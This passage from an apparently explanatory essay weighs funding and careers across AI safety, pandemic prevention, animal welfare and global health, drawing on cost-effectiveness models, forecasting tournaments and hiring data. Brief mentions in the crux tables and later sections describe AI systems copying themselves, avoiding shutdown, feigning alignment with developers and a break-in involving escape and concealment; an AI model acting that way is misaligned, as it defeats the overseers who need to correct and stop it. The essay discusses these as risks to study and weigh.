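| Good global health programme | 39 | 31 |
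| Carp welfare | 36 | 2 |
| Programme at GiveWell's funding bar | 21 | 16 |
| Shrimp welfare | 7.8 | 0 |
| Cash for poor households | 1.7 | 1 |

A donor who maximises expected value would fund chicken welfare first, with AI safety a distant second. A risk-averse donor would also fund chicken welfare first, but would put AI safety last because the AI safety project might make things worse. The value of shrimp welfare falls to zero under some attitudes to risk because it did no good in 81% of the simulations, whereas chicken welfare did some good in 81% of them.

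The figure for AI safety depends on a small chance of extremely good outcomes. If a donor ignores the most extreme 0.1% of outcomes, it falls from 154 to 27, which is between GiveWell's bar and a good health programme. If she ignores the most extreme 1%, it falls to zero. Philosophers disagree about how to treat such small probabilities, and ignoring them moves AI safety from second place to near the bottom.

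The inputs for AI are placeholders, so its place in the table is not a finding. The default project costs between $8 billion and $28 billion, with a 97.3% chance of no effect and a 70% chance that any effect is good. These numbers are not based on any experiment or historical record. If the chance of having an effect were about 13% instead of 2.7%, AI safety would match chicken welfare. Assuming good and bad effects are equally large, the project would be two and a half times as valuable if every effect were good. The pandemic projects rest on similar guesses, with a 60% chance of no effect and a 70% chance that any effect is good.

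The project is also so large that its average value per dollar may be a poor estimate of what the next dollar would achieve. It would cost several times what Coefficient Giving plans to commit to AI in 2026, whereas the next dollar would go to the best opportunities that still lack money.

How much a donor values animals matters just as much. If she thinks a chicken's suffering counts for a fifth of what the model assumes, she should rank AI safety slightly above chicken welfare. She would have to divide the model's value by about 18 before a good health programme matched chicken welfare. Valuing future people more highly raises the figures for AI safety and pandemic prevention but not the others. If it made human survival ten times as valuable, the figure for AI safety would rise to 1,540, more than twice the figure for chickens. But for somebody who ignores the most extreme 1% of outcomes,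 the figure for AI safety would stay at zero.

### A fund that gives to every cause

Rethink Priorities has since built a more elaborate model and now uses it to allocate donations. In May it opened the Cross-Cause Fund for donors who want their money to go wherever the next dollar does the most good (Rethink Priorities, 2026). The fund divides donations among eight specialist funds: two for global health, three for animal welfare, and one each for AI safety, pandemics and nuclear weapons. The first round paid out more than $700,000, which is tiny compared with Coefficient Giving's budget. The fund is more interesting as a public attempt to write down every assumption needed to compare causes.

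The model first estimates what each fund achieves in each of six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years ahead. It then scores the funds under 14 worldviews, which differ in their attitude to risk and in how much weight they give to animals and to later periods. It splits the money by adding up the results, with more weight on the worldviews that the researchers find more convincing. It allocates $2 million at a time and lowers a fund's score as the fund receives more, so a large budget is more spread out than a small one.

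Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* works through examples using data from March 2026. The table compares two donors who care only about humans and give some weight to the distant future. One maximises expected value. The other distrusts the most optimistic estimates, so she gives rapidly falling weight to outcomes above the 97.5th percentile and almost none to those above the 99th.

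| Fund | Score for the donor who maximises expected value | Score for the donor who distrusts the best outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | 11.2 × 10³⁰ | −0.5 × 10³⁰ |
| Nuclear weapons | 11.1 × 10³⁰ | −0.5 × 10³⁰ |
| AI safety | 1.1 × 10³⁰ | −27.1 × 10³⁰ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead exposure | 18,689 | 16,994 |

The huge numbers come from people who might live more than 500 years from now, even though both donors give those people only a tenth of full weight. With $10 million to give, the donor who maximises expected value gives it all to pandemic prevention, while the cautious donor gives it all to GiveWell. AI safety receives nothing in this example or any of the others, including one with $100 million to spend.

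GiveWell's score barely changes because its results are fairly predictable. The scores of the other three causes turn negative because the cautious donor discounts only the best outcomes. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of saving a million lives and a 0.5% chance of causing a million deaths. Its expected value is 5,000 lives saved. If we ignore the top 1% of outcomes and keep the bottom 1%, it becomes 5,000 lives lost. If we ignore both, it becomes zero. A person who distrusts extreme claims in general should ignore both, so the enormous negative score for AI safety reflects giving more weight to unlikely harms than to unlikely benefits.

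A donor who can't decide between the two attitudes could average the scores, weighted by her confidence in each attitude. By my calculation from the table, pandemic prevention would average above zero if she were about 4% confident in maximising expected value, but AI safety would require about 96% confidence.

Averaging can also send all the money to the cause favoured by a view the donor thinks unlikely, if that view's estimates of value are large enough. In one example, a donor has only 20% confidence in maximising expected value, but all $10 million goes to pandemic prevention. If the money is divided among the views instead, $8 million goes to GiveWell and $2 million to pandemic prevention. The fund combines several such methods, which is a more formal version of Karnofsky's worldview diversification.

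Including a view that values animals spreads the money across more causes. If that view gets 40% of the weight, the view that favours the far future gets 45% and the cautious human view gets 15%, then $100 million is divided into $40 million for animal welfare, $27 million for pandemics, $18 million for nuclear weapons and $15 million for GiveWell.

The real fund uses 14 worldviews, more than these examples do. When it opened, animal welfare got 46% of the money, according to a commenter on the announcement. AI safety shared the other 54% with pandemics, nuclear weapons and global health. Five of the worldviews, with a combined weight of 30%, exclude everything more than 100 years away, which removes most of the longtermist case for AI safety.

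With the March inputs, a person who cares only about humans would rank AI safety first only if they valued the distant future, accepted long shots, and believed that the AI fund lowers extinction risk at least ten times as effectively as the researchers assumed. None of the examples covers someone who accepts long shots but counts only people alive today, the view behind Shulman and Thornley's argument for safety spending.

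### Why a bigger AI discount hardly helps AI safety

The commenter who gave the 46% figure was surprised that so much money went to animals when AI might soon make that work irrelevant. In the discussion, Rethink Priorities' chief executive, Marcus Davis, explained that the model already cut the value of everything except AI safety by 40% for this reason. He based this figure, which he called an approximation, on informal conversations with several people who work on AI or on comparing causes. The cut is larger than the 26% in the malaria example.

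Davis said that even a 90% cut wouldn't send much more money to AI safety. The scores in the table, which don't include such a cut, may explain why. A 90% cut would lower the pandemic fund's score from 11.2 to 1.12, still slightly above AI safety's 1.10. It would lower GiveWell's score for the cautious donor to about 2,000, but AI safety would still score far below zero because that donor distrusts long shots.

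The fund has since replaced the single cut with a separate multiplier for each recipient, according to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*. The multiplier is below one if AI will probably make the recipient's work less effective, and above one if AI will help, for example by speeding up research. This fits the 2025 argument for judging projects case by case, and it makes the result depend on eight guesses about AI instead of one.

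Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* gives three reasons for not putting all the money into AI safety: many of the projects are highly speculative, health programmes help people who are suffering now, and even slight risk aversion favours spreading the money. The second reason is weaker than the others, because most of the people AI safety would protect from a catastrophe in the next decade are also alive today. Rethink Priorities also says that beliefs about animals, risk and our ignorance of the far future affect how the money should be divided at least as much as cost-effectiveness does. Someone who disagrees with the result may therefore still accept the evidence about every charity.

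Animal welfare does well partly because its effects are easier to observe, but its figures also involve guesswork. In the comments on Rethink Priorities' *cross cause fund our first distribution round*, the researcher Laura Duffy explained an estimate for The Humane League, a charity that campaigns against cages for hens. The charity reported freeing two hens per dollar between 2015 and 2024. Duffy multiplied this by between 6 and 15 to allow for campaigns bringing reforms forward, then cut the result by 70% because the next dollar probably does less than past dollars. Combining that with an outside estimate of 11 hens per dollar gave about 10, with a range from 3.6 to 29. The top of this range is eight times the bottom, but both ends are positive, whereas nobody can be sure that the effect of AI safety work is positive.

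The value of a hen or a shrimp is much harder to estimate. The fund's online quiz lets donors try their own assumptions, and at launch the lowest nonzero weight it offered for shrimp was 0.1% of a human's. A commenter pointed out that a weight based on the number of neurons would be about a thousand times lower. Someone who holds that view still gives shrimp some value, but should in practice donate to help humans.

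Critics have also questioned who made these choices. One commenter said that half the research team had previously advocated for animal welfare and that none had a special interest in global health. Davis disputed this, noting that the project's leader began in global health research, but he agreed that no organisation in effective altruism is unbiased on this question. Six of the eight funds belong to organisations that have given grants to Rethink Priorities. Those six include the AI safety fund, all three animal welfare funds and one of the two global health funds, so it isn't obvious which cause any bias would favour.

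### Pandemic prevention as the closest rival

For people who mainly want to prevent extinction, the hardest choice is between AI safety and pandemic prevention. The 2023 model put AI safety slightly ahead, at 154 to 132, but the examples from March 2026 put pandemic prevention ahead by a factor of ten. The danger can't have changed that much in under three years, so most of the difference must come from the inputs and the projects each model included.

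Ord thinks the existential risk from AI is about three times as high as the risk from engineered pandemics. On his figures, pandemic prevention is ten times as effective per dollar as AI safety only if a dollar removes about 30 times as large a share of the pandemic risk as it would of the AI risk. That is possible, since known measures such as early warning and protective equipment address much of the pandemic danger, but it is a strong assumption. In *Cross-Cause Fund*, Rethink Priorities says it is less confident in how it divides money between AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons than in the rest of its split. Small changes in the share of extinction risk it assigns to each can move much of the money.

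AI may also raise the value of preventing pandemics. One researcher on the 2025 analysis gave the example of making it harder to buy the ingredients for a biological weapon. At present this does only moderate good, because few people would know how to use them. Suppose 1% of would-be attackers have the knowledge and half of those can get the materials, so 0.5% are capable of an attack. Controls that halve access to materials lower this to 0.25%. If AI raises the share with the knowledge to 20%, the same controls lower the capable share from 10% to 5%, stopping twenty times as many attackers.

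The fund's original method allowed for none of this. The fund applied the 40% cut to pandemic prevention as well, reasoning that AI might make today's efforts irrelevant. Davis said he could imagine a different figure for pandemics in later versions, because some AI catastrophes could involve a pathogen. Better protective equipment, for instance, would help against both natural diseases and those designed by an AI system.

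A person who doubts that AI is dangerous still has good reason to fund pandemic prevention, such as protective equipment, because ordinary pandemics will go on happening. If AI does turn out to be dangerous, some of their money will also have reduced that risk. A donor to AI safety has less protection against being wrong, since much of that research will have little use if powerful AI turns out to be easy to control. But protective equipment can't stop an AI system from seizing power without causing a pandemic, so anyone who thinks a takeover is the main danger still needs to fund AI safety directly.

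## When a cheap investigation should come before a large commitment

Someone who can't decide between AI safety and another cause can take a smaller step before committing to either. She can spend a few weeks investigating a claim she doubts, as Kaufman did with his month of interviews. Or she can leave the claim unsettled and back a small project that will do a lot of good if the claim is true and none if it is false. An investigation is useful only if it might change a later decision, but a small project can be worth backing even if nobody learns anything from it.

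### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* is the expected gain from learning something before making a decision. It equals the expected good from the best choice made with the information, minus the expected good from the best choice made without it. If every possible finding would lead to the same choice, the value is zero.

Suppose a person is deciding whether to work on AI safety, and her crux is whether safety methods developed on today's models will still work on much more capable ones. Her work would do 10 units of good a year if they do, and nothing if they don't. She thinks there is a 30% chance that they will, so AI safety is worth 3 units a year in expectation. She could also take a job in global health that does 4 units a year, and without more information she should take that job.

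She could first spend three months testing the crux, giving up the 1 unit of good she would have done in the health job during that time. The test comes out positive 70% of the time if the crux holds and 20% of the time if it doesn't.

- The chance of a positive result is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 35%.
- After a positive result, the chance that the crux holds is 0.21 ÷ 0.35 = 60%. AI safety is then worth 6 units a year, so she should choose it.
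- After a negative result, the chance is about 14%. AI safety is then worth 1.4 units a year, so she should take the health job.
- On average she does 0.35 × 6 + 0.65 × 4 = 4.7 units a year, compared with 4 without the test.

The extra 0.7 units a year come to about 6.8 units over the rest of a ten-year plan. She should therefore run the test, although it will probably come out negative and leave her in the job she would have taken anyway. Even a perfect test would add only 1.8 units a year, or about 17.5 over the same period, which is the most that any investigation of this crux could be worth.

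She also needs time to use the test's result. If the work matters for less than about 1.7 years, the test isn't worth doing. Kokotajlo's latest median date is a little over two years away. If her work stopped mattering then, the test would gain about 1.4 units and use up 1.

Suppose instead that the test is weaker, and comes out positive 50% of the time if the crux holds and 40% of the time if it doesn't. A positive result would raise her probability from 30% to only 35%, and AI safety is a better choice than the health job only above 40%. Neither result could change her choice, so the weaker test has no value for this decision.

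The original test is also worth nothing to people who are already fairly sure:

| Chance she gives the crux beforehand | Choice without the test | Extra good per year from the test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Health | 0 |
| 30% | Health | 0.7 |
| 40% | Either | 1.2 |
| 50% | AI safety | 0.7 |
| 70% | AI safety | 0 |

The investigation helps only people who start with a probability between 16% and 64%. Those who know enough to design one have usually made up their minds, which may be one reason people run so few.

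But one person can run a test and publish the result. If 50 undecided people in her position used the result, they would gain about 340 units in total, and the test would still cost only 1. An investigation that is too expensive for a student can therefore be well worth the money for a large funder.

### Small bets on an unsettled claim

She could instead spend the three months on a project that helps only if the crux holds. At a 30% chance that it holds, the project would have to do more than 3.3 units in that case to beat the 1 unit she would give up in the health job. Three months of ordinary AI safety work would do only 2.5 units if the crux holds, or 0.75 in expectation. Doing more than 3.3 is most plausible in a new area, where the first few months of work can achieve far more than later ones.

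AI governance began as a bet of this kind. In his essay for Forethought, Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help. If AI had stalled, the early work would have done much less good. This example makes such bets look better than they are, because people rarely discuss the fields that turned out not to be needed.

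Some small projects also provide information, as when a person tries out a job before committing to it.

### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that informed its beliefs about AI. Nick Beckstead, who worked there, wrote that AI might turn out to be "a misguided sideshow", or that the fund might need to focus on it even more, or on different parts of the problem. He expected the right answer to redirect hundreds of millions of dollars.

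He published his own probabilities and how far an entrant would have to move them to win $500,000:

| Claim | Beckstead's probability | Move it to |
|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it leads to extinction or drastically limits humanity's future | 15% | 7% or 35% |
| AGI arrives by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% |
| AGI arrives by January 2100 | 60% | 30% |

Anyone who moved either of the first two estimates below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million. The fund also promised at least six smaller prizes, worth at least $195,000 in total, whether or not it changed its mind.

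The design was economical for the fund, which would pay the biggest prizes only if it learned something important. Entrants took most of the risk, since they might work for months and win nothing. They also had to persuade a judge with a stake in the result. Beckstead acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake, so he arranged for a panel of superforecasters to review some entries and recommend its own prizes.

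FTX filed for bankruptcy before the three months were up, and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead then wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay the prizes.

Open Philanthropy (2023) revived the idea on a smaller scale in March 2023, with $225,000 in prizes for six essays on the first two of these questions. It accepted anything published since the day the Future Fund announced its prizes, to help people who had already started work for that contest. It received 135 entries.

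*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six winners, at least four of whom argued that AI is less dangerous or that AGI will arrive later. One of the two top prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets aren't pricing in transformative AI within 30 years. Another winner estimated a less than 1% chance that an AI system would, by default, only pretend to share its developers' goals.

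Open Philanthropy considered the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament the best recent challenge to its views on AI, and gave the institute $75,000 for it. This was separate from the $6.3 million in grants it had already recommended for the institute's later research.

Schukraft didn't report that any entry had changed a probability estimate or a grant, and he noted that other judges could reasonably have picked different winners. But the prizes totaled $300,000, less than a thousandth of what the same funder committed to AI in 2025, so a very small improvement in its grants would have paid for them.

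An essay contest is a weak test, however, because at least one of 135 entrants will probably write a persuasive case for almost any position, true or false. A persuasive essay is therefore like a positive result from the weaker test above, which was nearly as likely if the crux was false as if it was true.

The two contests also covered the size of the danger and the date AGI might arrive, but not whether more work would lower the risk. Lowering the estimated danger from 15% to 7% roughly halves the value of the work, but estimates of how much the work reduces the risk differ by much more than a factor of two. A prize for better evidence on how much the work helps might have been more useful, though its entries would have been harder to judge.

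### Sceptics and worried researchers look for their cruxes

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute took a more systematic approach by running an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI spent eight weeks on it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well.

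Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with somebody from the other group and tried to summarise that person's views. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31. If everybody had worked the median hours for their group, the total would be about 1,200 hours, or seven to eight months of full-time work for one person.

By the end, each side could state the other's arguments well, but they still disagreed. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six people in the worried group who lowered their estimates did so mainly because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

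The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. For each of the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers used these answers to calculate how likely each participant would think a catastrophe was if the event didn't happen. The table shows group medians for some of the events, with the worried group's figure first in the second column. Each median was calculated separately, so the figures in a row aren't exactly consistent with each other.

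| Event by 2030 | Chance that it happens (worried / sceptics) | Worried group's estimate of catastrophe if it happens / if not | Sceptics' estimate if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator such as METR concludes that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| At least three of five named safety researchers halve their own estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
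| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.1% |
| The US government requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Learning whether the event in the first row had happened would bring the groups together more than any other answer, but only slightly. The researchers expected it to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Six popular questions, including the last two in the table, had no value to the median person in either group.

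Two people have a good crux when they disagree about whether something will happen but agree about what it would mean. Suppose Alice puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. They will agree almost completely in 2030. Among the participants, though, the evidence that would most change one group's estimate often left the other's unchanged.

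*All Forecasting Is Conditional Forecasting* offers the explanation that people who disagree often think about a problem in different terms, so asking both sides the same questions misses much of the difference between them. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of humans drove many less intelligent species extinct.

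For each group, the most informative event that could happen by 2030 was people like themselves changing their minds. This makes sense if they would do so because of new evidence, but it doesn't identify that evidence. None of the superforecasters will change their minds if each waits for the others to do so first.

### Changing a belief and changing a decision

The institute measured how much a person expects an answer to change her beliefs, and calls this the value of information. This differs from the expected gain from a better decision, and the two can give very different rankings.

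If each doubling of the field removes 2% of the risk and a typical recruit could save 300 lives in another career, as assumed earlier, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would want about 770 people in AI safety. About 1,300 already work there, so she should advise the next person to work elsewhere. If she put the risk at 1%, she would want about 7,700 and should advise that person to join. The finding in the first row of the table could therefore reverse a sceptic's decision, even though it would close little of the gap with the worried group.

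A worried participant whose estimate fell from 25% to 6% would have changed her mind much more. But on the same assumptions, she would still want tens of thousands of people in the field, so the same person should still join.

One participant in the sceptical group thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". Two months of argument about the probability couldn't have changed that person's conclusions about policy.

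The groups also agreed on more than you would expect from their headline numbers. Both expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. A sceptic can therefore accept much of the long-term danger and still think later generations will have time to deal with it.

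Twenty-two people are too few to settle much, and Open Philanthropy both paid for the study and recommended many of the worried participants. But the results are consistent with those of other adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

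### Better questions, and the first answers

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better cruxes by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked each person which events would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and what would make those events more likely. They turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions, which eight superforecasters rated.

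For events due by 2030, the new questions were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Even so, the superforecasters would learn only about 6% as much from the answer to the best question in the study as from being told whether AI will cause extinction, and 0.3% as much from the answer to the best website question.

The most informative question was whether, by 2050, AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffective. This is a poor basis for deciding whether to start work on AI safety, because anyone who waits for a yes will start after a disaster. The second most informative question was whether AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year, which would be an earlier warning but still a late one.

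McCaslin and colleagues also warn that the method takes a lot of labour. They suggest writing only one or two questions per interview, or using language models for some of the work.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. These results therefore give an undecided reader little reason to trust one group more than the other about extinction. Both groups also sometimes underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

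The Forecasting Research Institute now follows experts, superforecasters and the public over three years in a panel called LEAP. Its first report benefited from an outsider's check that took little effort. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it revised the report after a blogger known as titotal found an error in how it had treated a question about what other people would predict.

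In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability in 2028, while the median expert expected this in 2030. Superforecasters also expect AGI slightly sooner than experts do. If superforecasters still worry less about extinction, slower timelines would no longer explain why.

### Is research on timelines overrated?

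In *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022), Miles Brundage, who then worked on AI policy at OpenAI, argued that better forecasts of AGI are less useful than they seem. He thought the early work had been valuable because it showed that AGI this century was a serious possibility. But by 2022, surveys, books and quotations from leading researchers already supported this, and he doubted that more such evidence would persuade anyone who still rejected it.

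His stronger argument was that most of what people need to do is the same whether AGI is ten years away or thirty. Companies should assess the risks of their systems more rigorously and coordinate on safety, governments should start regulating, and both should hire competent people. He and his colleagues had also confidently and correctly predicted that AI would get much better at language and images between 2020 and 2022, but this didn't help them prepare much, because they still had to examine each system once it existed and persuade people who had ignored the forecasts.

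Brundage said he would reconsider if someone showed him realistic cases where different AGI arrival dates called for substantially different policies. He also allowed that extreme differences matter, such as one year versus a hundred. An individual choosing between a job and a master's degree faces a case of this kind, as does a donor deciding how fast to spend. Forecasts now range from about two years to several decades, which is wide enough to affect anyone considering a long training course. Brundage's argument is more convincing for a government choosing policies, or for someone choosing between AI safety and vaccines.

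Evidence about timelines also goes out of date quickly. A randomised trial by METR found that AI models from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), newer models speed them up, but METR can no longer measure the gain in the same way. Some programmers refused to take part or held back some of their work, which probably made the measured gain too small.

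Other estimates of the speed-up differ widely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites a survey of Anthropic's staff in which the average answer was 4 times, a private estimate of 1.7 times, and the much lower figures from METR's trial. Even if the lowest of these is right, Kokotajlo's milestone would arrive only about two years later. That could matter to someone deciding whether to start a three-year course, but not to most people choosing a cause.

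Ord objects to waiting for the uncertainty about dates to clear. He thinks this is very unlikely to happen until transformative AI arrives, when only the most hurried responses will still be possible. He compares the approach of AGI to hikers walking up into a cloud, who find it hard to say when the mist becomes the cloud. In February an article in *Nature* argued that today's best AI already counts as AGI. Ord disagrees, but he thinks the question is already debatable, so people may still disagree about the date of AGI's arrival even after it has happened.

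*A Visualization of Changing AGI Timelines, 2023-2026* supports him, because it shows forecasts reversing direction repeatedly. Each change may have been a reasonable response to the evidence, but anyone who put off a decision until forecasters agreed would still not have made it.

Ord recommends hedging instead, by preparing for early dates more than their probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared then. He also advises people who take later dates seriously not to say things that would discredit them if AI is slow to arrive. Following this advice doesn't require new research on timelines.

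### Which claims are cheap to test

The claims that are cheap to test are mostly narrow ones:

| Disputed claim | A fairly cheap way to test it | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| An organisation could use more money well | Ask what it would do with the money and check what it did with its last grant | Whether that work lowers the risk |
| A safety method will work on future models | Repeat the experiment on each new generation | Whether it works on AI far more capable than any that exists |
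| AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | Have evaluators test current models under controlled conditions | Whether it would do so unprompted, and whether people could stop it |
| AI speeds up research | Run trials and examine companies' internal data | How much next year's models will help |
| AGI will arrive before 2035 | None, though trends can narrow the range | Most of the answer, until it is too late to use |
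| More safety work lowers existential risk on balance | None for the whole claim | Whether the benefits outweigh the harms |
| Future people count as much as people alive today | None, because it is a moral question | Everything except what each answer would imply |

The break-in at Hugging Face provided some unplanned evidence on the third claim. It involved escape and concealment, but it doesn't show that a model could keep itself running for long while people tried to shut it down.

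A large claim can depend on an assumption that is cheap to test. The donor who estimated that doubling technical work removes at most 8% of the risk from AI assumed an even chance that improvements carry over to much more capable models. A few months of experiments on several generations of models could raise that chance to 80% or lower it to 10%. Her limit would then be about 13% in the first case and below 2% in the second, a difference of a factor of eight.

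Even when nobody can test a claim in time, she can find out whether it would change her decision. If she would give to AI safety whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, or to vaccines in both cases, she doesn't need to study timelines. If the claim would change her decision, a small project that succeeds only if the claim is true may be a better use of three months than more reading.

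## How one person's abilities and options change the answer

Even if AI safety is the best problem for most altruists to work on, it may be the wrong one for a particular person. She might be bad at the available jobs, or somebody just as good might do the work if she didn't. She can check some of this in a few weeks, but nobody can check the odds of an AI catastrophe that quickly.

### The problem times the person

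*Personal fit* is how productive a given person would be in a job, compared with the typical person who would otherwise hold it. 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* treats it as a multiplier:

impact = average impact of the job × personal fit

Suppose a typical worker does five times as much good in AI safety as in pandemic prevention. A biologist expects to be 0.3 times as productive as the typical safety researcher, but twice as productive as the typical pandemic worker. If the typical pandemic worker does 1 unit of good, she would do 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 units in AI safety and 1 × 2 = 2 in pandemic prevention, so she should choose pandemic prevention.

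Her fit differs between the two jobs by a factor of 6.7 (2 ÷ 0.3), which is enough to outweigh a fivefold difference between the problems, but not a thousandfold difference like the one many longtermists see between AI safety and bed nets. People who disagree about the size of that difference will therefore also disagree about how much their own talents should count.

How well someone fits depends on the job, though, and people can work on the same problem in many different jobs. The biologist might be a weak machine-learning researcher but excellent at judging whether an AI model could help someone make a pathogen. She should compare her best job in AI safety with her best job outside it, and these may not be the first jobs she thinks of.

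### How much people differ at work

In a study of expert performance that 80,000 Hours cites, the most prolific tenth of workers made about half of all contributions, or about five times the average per person. The least productive half made about 15%, or about 0.3 times the average per person. The differences are smaller in ordinary jobs, where the top tenth produce about a quarter of the output, according to 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021). They are far larger among start-up founders, about 1% of whom held 80% of the equity in one sample.

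These figures describe past success, some of which was luck. A lottery also has a few enormous winners, but nobody can identify them in advance. The review found the clearest evidence of predictable differences in science, where, for example, International Mathematical Olympiad scores predict how much people later publish.

Differences in success can also exaggerate differences in the quality of the work. In *How much does performance differ between people*, a discussion of the review, one commenter pointed out that almost nobody buys the tenth-best economics textbook. A slightly better book can win most of the sales, and the same may be true of citations. If the second-best safety researcher would have had nearly the same idea a month later, the best one's citations greatly overstate her contribution.

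Employers find it hard to predict how well people will perform. Structured interviews are the best selection method in 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful*. Their correlation with later performance is 0.42, so they account for less than a fifth of the variation in performance between people. Years of experience have a correlation of only 0.07.

MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, places about 120 people with mentors in each round. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive rounds, though each figure is based on fewer than 70 fellows. A wider analysis by MATS (2026) found that a coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated them.

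Mentors rated only the people MATS admitted, most of whom were already strong, so applications may be better at identifying applicants who would have struggled. But Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found a similar problem at medical schools, where nothing in the applications of students training as both doctors and researchers predicted how they did on the programme.

The biologist should therefore distrust her figures of 0.3 and 2. If her guesses are about as accurate as a structured interview, with a correlation of roughly 0.4, a crude correction is to raise each figure to the power 0.4, which moves them towards the average, to about 0.6 and 1.3. AI safety then scores 3.1 and pandemic prevention 1.3, which reverses the answer. The correlation would have to be above about 0.85 for pandemic prevention to stay ahead.

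Someone with ten years of published work may know her abilities in her own field that well, but a student almost certainly doesn't. For students, a large gap between problems should usually count for more than a hunch about talent. But the factor of five is also a guess and deserves the same suspicion.

### Who would do the job otherwise

A person's contribution also depends on what would happen without her. Say a new hire does 1 unit of good a year. If she turned the job down, there would be a 30% chance that it stayed empty and a 70% chance that the employer hired a runner-up who does 0.9 units a year. By taking the job, she adds an expected 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37 units a year.

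That leaves out the runner-up, who will do something else. If she would do half as much good in another safety job, the total rises to about 0.69. The value of the job the new hire gives up needs the same correction, since a doctor who leaves a popular hospital may also have a good replacement.

Places in AI safety are hard to get. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to a comment on *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. The table gives MATS's summer 2026 results, from *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Applicants could choose more than one track, so some are counted in several.

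| Track | Applicants | Offers | Share with an offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |
| All applicants | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% |

*AI safety undervalues founders*, a 2025 post by someone who helped to build MATS, reports that fellowship applications were growing by a factor of 1.8 a year, and the number of working researchers by a factor of only 1.25. If both trends continued, the number of applicants per working researcher would double in just under two years. The author argues from this that the field needs more people to found and run organisations, and admits to an obvious conflict of interest.

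But employers also complain that they can't find people. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, says talent limits its growth more than money does. METR has 35 staff and offers up to $503,000 a year, according to a Business Insider report summarised by the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026). Anthropic recently offered professors, founders and senior engineers the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year for short research placements, and didn't require a background in machine learning.

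In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said there were too few senior people to supervise juniors. Because organisations couldn't train newcomers, they hired only people who needed little supervision. In June 2026, *AIS Hiring Snapshot* found that only 11 of 69 safety jobs stated a minimum level of experience, but the median minimum among those 11 was four years.

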